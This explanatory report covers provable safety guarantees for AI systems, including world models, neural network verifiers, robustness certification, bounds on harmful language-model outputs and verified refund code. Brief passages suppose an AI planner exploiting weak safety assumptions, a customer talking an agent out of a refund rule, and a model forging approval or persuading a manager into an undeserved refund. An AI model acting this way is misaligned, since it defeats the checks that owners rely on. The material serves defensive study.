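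A world model can be wrong for the same reasons that a test can be unrepresentative. If warehouse staff learn that the vehicle always stops and begin to run across its path, both the old trials and the assumed walking speed of 1.5 m/s are out of date. The advantage of the model is that the assumed speed is written down, so somebody can check whether staff are moving faster. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining inexpensive tests with more ambitious guarantees, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

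### Known and unknown probabilities

Suppose somebody stands 2 m ahead of the vehicle, which can stop in time on a dry floor but not on a wet one. If good records show that 5% of such encounters happen on wet floor, the probability of a collision is 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues call uncertainty Bayesian when people can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian when they have no sound basis for doing so.

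The second case arises if a contractor mops at hours that nobody records. The owner may know only that the wet share is between 1% and 20%. The engineers can then keep a set of models, one for every share in that range, and require the specification to hold in all of them. The verifier can guarantee only that the collision probability is at most 20%. This is higher than the 10.5% they would get from the midpoint of the range, but they have no evidence for the midpoint. The 20% bound still holds if the contractor mops more often than expected, provided the wet share doesn't exceed 20%.

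A person's behaviour is harder to model than the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do without assigning probabilities. The engineers could assume that at every moment the person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s. In the 2.3 s the vehicle takes to stop on a wet floor, the person can come at most 3.45 m closer, whatever path they take. The proof for somebody who walks straight at the vehicle therefore also covers somebody who hesitates, turns round or bends down. The assumption is an over-approximation because it includes movements that nobody makes, such as changing direction a hundred times a second.

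Allowing for those extra movements has no drawback here, but allowing for others would make the vehicle less useful. If the engineers also allow for people who run at 5 m/s, the distance on a wet floor grows to 2.6 + 5 × 2.3 = 14.1 m. A vehicle that stopped whenever anyone came within 14 m would deliver few pallets in a busy warehouse.

Engineers may also doubt the world model as a whole. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then the probability that it does so in reality is at least

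(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose each encounter is a step and ε is one in 10,000. After a day of 500 encounters the guarantee is about 95%, but after 30 days it is 22%. The vehicle will probably do better, since a wrong model does not always lead to a collision. Only a smaller ε, not a better proof, can raise the 22%. To support even an ε of one in 10,000 from observation alone, the engineers need the same 30,000 encounters as in a trial, with the model right in every one.

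### Written, learned and mixed models

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. The assumptions in handwritten models are the easiest to inspect. But nobody can write an accurate model of an economy or an ecosystem by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to supply many models. They warn that many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

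Suppose a program learns a vehicle's dry stopping distance from tests at 1 m/s and 2 m/s, which give 0.55 m and 1.6 m, and fits a straight line through the two results. At 1.5 m/s the line gives 1.08 m, slightly more than the true 1.01 m, which is a safe error. At 3 m/s it gives 2.65 m, but the vehicle needs 3.15 m. Further tests between 1 and 2 m/s would suggest that the line is accurate and slightly cautious. The physics formula gives the right distance at 3 m/s as long as the brakes and the delay stay the same.

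A language model can also write a world model as a readable program, which experts can check. In the SysMoBench tests of software models, the agent Specula, which explored the code itself, did far better than language models that were given the code. This is encouraging for systems that an AI can examine and run as often as it needs to, but an AI would not have that kind of access to a warehouse full of people.

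Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal addresses the overconfidence directly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a 2024 version, in which a neural network learns to estimate how probable each of many theories is in the light of the data. With T for a theory and D for the data, Bayes' rule says that

P(T | D) is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T).

Suppose all the brake tests took place on dry floors. One theory holds that the brakes always deliver 2 m/s², and another that they deliver 2 m/s² on dry floors and 1 m/s² on wet ones. Both predict the test results equally well, so if their probabilities were 70% and 30% before the tests, they are the same afterwards. A program that keeps only the simplest theory that fits would drive onto a wet floor without allowing for weaker braking. A program that keeps both would calculate a 30% chance of hitting a person 2 m ahead there, which is high enough to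 forbid the move. A single brake test on a wet floor would show which theory is right.

In this role the Scientist AI predicts the consequences of actions that a separate system proposes. The Scientist AI proposal also encourages theories that people can read. One weakness is that the probabilities cannot account for spilt oil if no theory includes it. Another is that exact calculation over a rich set of theories is usually infeasible, and the network's approximation approaches the right answer only as the network grows or trains for longer. Dalrymple and colleagues place the approach at level 2, or level 4 if the resulting model passes further checks.

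Many systems will probably need a mixture of modelling methods. The warehouse engineers could write down the physics of braking, learn from records how often each aisle is wet, and assume only a maximum speed for people. The guarantee is then no more certain than the least certain part the proof uses.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple set out to put the idea into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research. The agency committed £59 million to the programme, Safeguarded AI. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what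 the AI proposes.

The plan had three strands. The first would create the tools, including a language for world models, specifications and certificates. The second would train AI to use them, and the third would apply the results. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on the applications strand by April 2025.

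The language has to combine kinds of mathematics that engineers usually keep apart. Even the warehouse vehicle needs several of them, since a brake command is either on or off, motion is continuous, the probability that the floor is wet may be known or unknown, and the vehicle perceives its surroundings with a neural network. Ammann wants a single framework for all of these. Its specifications could also compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, for example by limiting how much more likely an injury becomes when the vehicle drives than when it stays parked.

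In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this training to the tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI while the riskiest models might still be kept from open release, but that hope had failed. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

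By December 2026 ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Some of the theory projects have closed and others continue, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. In one of the physical applications, a team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA is still building and testing the general toolkit, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The programme has produced theory and models, but ARIA does not yet list an AI system that controls a physical process under a proved guarantee.

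ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the prospects for international agreement, and does not cite a failed attempt to model the physical world. Even so, the programme will now provide less evidence on the most doubtful part of the 2024 proposal. Software runs in environments that people designed and largely documented, so they are much easier to model than a street or a hospital ward.

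### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names an essay by Andrew Dickson as one of the two most substantial critiques. Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software but doubts that it can soon provide strong guarantees about the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

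Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and must refuse to make harmful sequences. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A scan of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

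Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies that proving something narrower can still be useful. The machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved authority. Engineers would then need to prove properties of the signatures and hardware, not of human cells. This would prevent unauthorised use, but the authority could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake. Omohundro also points out that proofs often need no simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far an ideal weight on a spring can swing, so nobody has to calculate its path to find that limit.

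The warehouse example supports Omohundro on this point. The engineers need only a maximum walking speed and a minimum braking performance, not an explanation of why people walk where they do or how rubber molecules grip concrete. Caution can also make up for missing data. If nobody knows which aisles are wet, the vehicle can treat them all as wet and drive at 1.4 m/s, so that a 50 m aisle takes 36 s instead of 25 s.

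But the example also shows that cautious assumptions have limits. On an oil spill that reduces braking to 0.2 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s needs 10.6 m to stop, even for a person who stands still. Somebody therefore has to choose a minimum braking rate, which only measurements and good housekeeping can justify. If the model also allows people to run out from behind any shelf at any distance, a vehicle is safe only if it never moves. Dickson's objection therefore leaves the proof valid, but it limits how much useful work a vehicle can do under a proof that covers every case.

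Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, objects that Dickson misdescribes the goal, because the 2024 proposal allows a nonzero limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answers that the most important uses involve adversaries, who would search for the remaining failures, so the guarantee would have to be close to certain. For the vehicle, a small probability of collision may be acceptable if nobody is trying to cause one, but it is much less reassuring if a saboteur can pour oil on the floor.

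The two sides also disagree about engineering rules. Omohundro notes that bridges built to such rules stand for decades, and proposes using software to prove that an AI's design follows them. Another participant replies that these rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. In the warehouse, an AI planner rewarded only for fast deliveries might similarly find routes on which the assumptions about people are least accurate.

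Dickson's last objection is that the recipient of a proof about a machine cannot verify it from the proof alone, as they could with a mathematical proof. Anyone can check the stopping-distance calculation, but a buyer also has to know that it still describes the vehicle in the loading bay. The brakes may have worn, or someone may have changed the software. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, which would help with altered software but not with worn brakes. The owner needs to test the brakes regularly. Dickson says such guarantees require this kind of continuing inspection, though here it involves only a few measurements. A customer who reaches a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. Ammann's 2026 plan lists the same difficulty among the programme's unsolved problems.

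Narrower questions are hardest to find when an AI mainly affects people's minds. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anybody could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The engineers could assume a maximum walking speed of 1.5 m/s instead of modelling the psychology of walking, but persuasion has no obvious equivalent. One defender of the approach would therefore restrict very capable systems to tasks with little room for persuasion, such as designing robots that install solar panels and speak to people only from a tightly structured script.

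## Proving properties of a neural network

The proof that the warehouse vehicle stops in time assumes that its network detects everyone within 4 m. Trials can estimate how often the network misses someone. A proof about the network must instead show that the output stays within a permitted set for every input in a stated region. For example, the region could be all pictures that differ slightly from one photograph of a worker, and the permitted set could be all outputs that indicate a person.

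A trained network is a fixed formula, so the question has a definite answer, but the region contains too many inputs to test one by one.

### A network with two neurons

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers set in training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

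y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The property holds because the network, like the three-line program, removes any minus sign from x.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both between 0 and 1. Their sum y is therefore between 0 and 2, which proves y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1. The bound is sound but loose because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 at once, although the first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

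Splitting the region at x = 0 gives the exact answer. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero, so y = x ≤ 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero, so y = −x ≤ 1. These two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 always holds.

A better form of bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the lines gives

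y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

because x cancels. This small network then needs no splitting at all. In a deep network the lines fit less well, and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer. At x = 0, for instance, the line (x + 1)/2 is at 0.5 while ReLU(x) is 0.

For a lower bound, the verifier can use any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1, since none of them rises above ReLU(x). The choice of slopes affects how tight the bound is. Slopes of 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other give y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bound, and the α in its name refers to them.

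### Branch and bound, and solvers

When the bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part, a procedure called branch and bound. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative. The β in its name refers to extra quantities used to include these sign conditions in the bounds. The verifier drops the cases that the bounds settle and splits the others again. A graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

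A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of positive and negative signs. Verification is feasible only because many neurons keep the same sign throughout the region and one good bound can settle a huge number of combinations at once.

Solver-based methods start by assuming that the property fails. For the two-neuron network, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy

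a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y > 1.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, x is a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property holds. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to networks with ReLU. It temporarily ignores the link between a neuron's sum and its output, so it might begin with x = 0, a = 1 and b = 1. It then repairs values that violate a ReLU, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs don't help. In this example, both cases give y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. The newer tool NeuralSAT also records why a combination of cases failed, so that it can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

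*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al., 2025) distinguishes complete from incomplete methods. With enough time, a complete method always produces a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete method, such as a single round of interval bounds, handles larger networks but may not determine whether the property holds.

### Advice for aircraft

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set in training). Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, which are scores for the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

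Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write properties that cover a range of situations. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The standard set has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

Verifiers originally took from seconds to days per question and did not finish some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) records that three tools have now answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

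Each failure comes with a counterexample, five numbers that engineers can feed into the network to see the forbidden output. They still have to judge how dangerous the failure is, because a property can be stricter than safety requires. The 139 proofs cover only the network's advice. Proving that two aircraft miss each other also requires a model of how both of them move. The verifier CORA can analyse a network together with such a model for a limited period, for example a network that steers a car and has to keep a safe distance.

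### Why no known method is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly whenever one exists would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

One way to see the difficulty is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and the puzzle requires "A or not B or C". The neuron

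ReLU(B − A − C)

outputs 1 only if A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, the single combination that violates the requirement. The network has one such neuron for every requirement and subtracts all their outputs from 1. The result is 1 only if all the requirements hold. Two more neurons per variable detect values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. Asking whether any input makes the network output 1 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

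VNN-COMP uses 100 networks of this kind to test verifiers, because the organisers know the right answers in advance. α,β-CROWN answered all 100 correctly, which is consistent with NP-completeness because that result concerns the worst case.

How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network is written. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more neurons whose sign is uncertain. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove or disprove.

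### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition tested 13 tools on 3,373 questions about networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN answered 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92%. A deliberately simple tool that searches once for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting still answered 46%.

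The results vary greatly between kinds of network. These are α,β-CROWN's:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
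| Small pictures, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but verifiers left far more questions about them unresolved. Their designers had already made them shallower and narrower than usual so that verifiers could handle them.

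A company can't use the 94% to estimate how many questions it could settle about its own network. Nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. The designers also select the questions. They dropped pictures that an older method could already verify, which makes the test harder, but they propose networks that the tools have some chance of handling.

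The traffic-sign networks are the most worrying for anyone building a vehicle. The best of the three recognises 96% of German signs in an ordinary test. The tools checked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the networks' answers, and none proved robustness in any case.

### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

A verifier is a program and can have faults. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect answer is a false proof. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

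A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network. On the transformer questions, a tool called ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. ACT may use a better method, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other networks. The designers had removed transformer cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty proof there could easily go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a certificate with every proof, so that a small, separate program could check the result without anyone having to trust the verifier.

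Rounding is a further source of error. Most verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before the addition gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from the verifier, so the network that runs in the vehicle is not exactly the one in the proof.

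Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when two outputs are almost equal. Suppose a proof shows that the score for "person" always exceeds the score for "no person" by at least 0.000001. A rounding error of 0.00001 could reverse the decision. Engineers can require a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or use a verifier that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

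Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. One tool could prove the exact property while another found an input that violated only the relaxed version. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that reports a proof.

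### What a robustness proof covers

Since no formula defines "all pictures with a person in them", researchers usually prove local robustness for networks that process camera images. They take one picture, allow every pixel value to change by at most a small amount ε, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. With ε = 2/255, each value can change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

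Such a proof does not show that the network's answer is right. If the warehouse network mistakes a crouching worker for a box, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake for every nearby picture, so the developers must check the label separately. The proof also covers only pictures close to the ones they already have.

Realistic changes often fall outside the region. If the lamps dim by 20%, a pixel with brightness 200 drops to 160, a change of 40 steps. A worker who bends down changes thousands of pixels completely. One VNN-COMP benchmark does use a physical change, camera movement, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 questions. But the benchmark only allows shifts of about 0.01 millimetres, which the warehouse vehicle travels in five millionths of a second, or rotations of about 0.00025 degrees.

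A generative network can describe larger changes. In another benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for every combination of inputs in a given range. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. Something similar could test the warehouse network on workers at every distance up to 4 m, though the proof would cover only people the generator can draw.

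The sentence benchmark is meant to test whether a classifier recognises, for example, every way of asking a chatbot whether it is human. It turns a question and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that contains them all. A new paraphrase may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

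*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes from such limits that developers should aim for statistical guarantees about the whole system. It argues that failures in learned networks are so easy to find that a flawless network is unlikely to exist for any real task. Local proofs could still support a statistical guarantee. If a verifier proves robustness around 9,000 of 10,000 randomly chosen pictures from the warehouse, the developers can estimate how often it could do the same for a new picture from the same source.

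### The accuracy given up for robustness

Most networks trained in the ordinary way are hard to prove robust, partly because many are not robust. Certified training makes networks easier to prove robust. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all images near each training example, and adjusts the network until even the worst output within those bounds gives the right answer.

This lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six networks trained with recent methods. Three are wider versions, with more neurons per layer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

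| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
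| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and ordinary networks classify well over 95% of them correctly. Networks protected against changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, misclassify more than 40% of unaltered pictures. A warehouse owner who uses a network to detect people would not accept that tradeoff, because a person the network misses in a normal picture is in more danger than one whose picture somebody has subtly altered.

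For changes of 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but this may be partly due to the verifier, which could not reach a verdict on 14.3% of pictures for the wide network within 1,000 seconds each. If a faster verifier proved all of those robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard one.

A company has to verify an unchanged model only once, as Dolcetti and colleagues point out, but it has to repeat the verification whenever it changes the model. For a vehicle with monthly software updates, a proof that takes weeks of computing would be out of date soon after it was finished.

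### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a network's neurons, so it works for networks too large for the verifiers described so far. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the most frequent answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change to the picture smaller than

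R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates all the pictures that receive a given answer from those that don't. If the network gives that answer with probability p, the boundary is σ Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture. Moving the picture onto the boundary reduces the probability to one half, and any smaller move leaves it above one half.

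Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from samples, which makes the guarantee statistical. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9993, and R is 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8. Ten times as many copies would raise R only to about 0.95.

A radius of 0.8 covers a drastic change to a single pixel value but only a faint change to the whole picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each value by one step of 1/255 makes a change of size √150,528/255 ≈ 1.5, which falls outside the guarantee. More noise would increase R if the network still worked well on the noisier pictures, but noise hides details the network needs, so accuracy falls. The vehicle would also have to run its network thousands of times for every picture, within a total delay of 0.3 s.

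### Bounds for language models

Language models are much larger than any network in the competition, and their inputs are harder to enclose in a region. The models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every text up to a given length. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

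A verifier that analyzes a network's internal computations can consider many texts at once. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replace each word with a region that contains the numerical codes of all its synonyms. Existing verifiers can't track such a region through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time. Their tests also suggest that robustness often fails for ordinary language, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

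*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks the next-token prediction of the complete 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, but only for tiny changes to the numerical codes. Its bounds depend on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 led to some false guarantees. A factor of 2 led to none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but at one of the settings it reduced the share of GPT-2 cases the method could certify from 54% to 40%. The lack of errors in 450 checks is good statistical evidence, but not proof that the method is sound.

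*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) considers a single prompt instead of a region. It calculates bounds on the probability that the model's answer satisfies a rule, such as "reveals no private email address", using the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.60, begins "The address is" with probability 0.25, and begins some other way with probability 0.15. The refusal satisfies the rule and the rest is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.60 and 1. BEAVER next explores the most probable unfinished answer. If the model continues "The address is" with a private address 80% of the time, then 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 of the total probability breaks the rule, and the upper bound falls to 0.80. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that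 no other order of exploration resolves all the answers above a chosen probability in fewer steps.

BEAVER was tested on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counted as risky if the model's probability of giving an acceptable answer was below 90%. In the toxicity test, BEAVER proved 281 prompts risky and one safe for Gemma-3-12B, and left 18 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, it proved 54 risky and 142 safe. Across the five models, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts in this test as a method that adds up the probabilities of randomly sampled answers, and it needed less computation. Each set of 300 prompts took under 25 minutes.

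These are the strongest guarantees so far for language models of this size, but they cover very little of what the models do. The answers were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length. "Safe" still allows up to one bad answer in ten. The bounds depend on an automatic judge of what counts as toxic or insecure, and they apply only to the tested prompts and one randomness setting. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the prompts at random from a large collection of attacks, so they can also generalize statistically to the rest. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models.

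### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

A proof about all of a model's inputs could be much shorter if somebody understood how the model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so each model can be run on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.9% across the models.

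The researchers then examined the models and found that they attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output, almost regardless of the order. A proof can use this by considering the largest number, the last number and one other, and assuming the worst case for the rest, instead of trying all combinations of four numbers. This proof needs about four million times fewer arithmetic operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. An even shorter proof needs a sixteenth as many operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

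Accuracy is lost because the explanation is incomplete. Each part of the model also contains small numbers that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof must assume they combine in the most harmful way unless somebody can explain why they don't. The more parts a model has, the faster these worst cases add up.

These proofs also had to be written by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to express the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of recognisable features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method gives informative bounds for single layers, but the errors grow so much from layer to layer that the bound for the complete model is too loose to guarantee anything.

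## Proving the software around the model

Verifiers can give guarantees about a whole language model only for short answers to particular prompts. A company that lets a model act on its behalf needs a guarantee that covers conversations nobody has seen yet. One way to get it is to prove properties of the software around the model instead. The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into payments, emails or changes to files. Engineers can read this software, so they can try to prove that it never carries out a forbidden action, whatever text the model produces.

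### A refund of more than £200

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers and issue refunds, but a member of staff must approve any refund over £200. The shop could put this rule in the model's instructions, but a persistent customer might talk the model out of it. A programmer therefore puts the rule into the payment code:

```
if amount <= 200 or approved:
    pay(order, amount)
else:
    reject()
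```

The verifier treats the amount as a symbol, as it treated x in the three-line program. On one path, the amount is at most £200 or somebody has approved it. On the other, the shop pays nothing. The rule therefore holds for every request, including requests from a model that a customer has tricked.

The proof depends on where "approved" comes from. If it is part of the model's request, the proof fails, because the verifier has to allow for a model that writes "approved" beside a £5,000 refund. For the proof to hold, the code has to read approvals from a staff system that the model cannot write to.

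The rule also allows three refunds of £150 on the same order. If the shop wants to limit the total, the code must remember what it has paid:

```
new_total = total[order] + amount
if amount > 0 and (new_total <= 200 or approved(order, new_total)):
    total[order] = new_total
    pay(order, amount)
else:
    reject()
```

The proof now uses induction. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. The code changes the total only if the new total is at most £200 or staff have approved it, so if the rule holds before a request, it also holds afterwards. The rule therefore holds after any number of requests.

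Without the condition that the amount is above zero, the model could request a refund of −£500 and then one of £700. The recorded total would be £200, although the customer had received £700 in one payment. A tester might never think of a negative refund, but a verifier would find this sequence if it also had to prove a limit on single payments.

None of this shows that a customer deserves a refund. A model would still obey the rule if it gave £150 to everyone who asked, or if it persuaded a manager to approve an undeserved refund of £5,000.

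### The refinement theorem

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) turns this strategy into a general theorem, with a proof checked in Dafny. The theorem applies to rules that depend only on the requested action, its details, its effect and the system's records. It covers a refund limit, for example, but not "never mislead a customer", because checking that rule requires interpreting what the model wrote.

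Engineers describe the system twice. The abstract description, M, is as simple as possible, and the detailed description, I, follows the real software. For the shop, M might hold one number for each order, the total refunded so far, while I holds a dated list of payments. In both, the AI supplies an action a, the system moves from state s to state s′, and it emits an event e, such as a payment. A rejected request produces an event with no effect. The safety rule is a condition on all four:

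Π(s, a, e, s′)

For the shop, Π could be "if e is a payment, the total in s′ is at most £200 or staff have approved it". The engineers then have to prove four statements.

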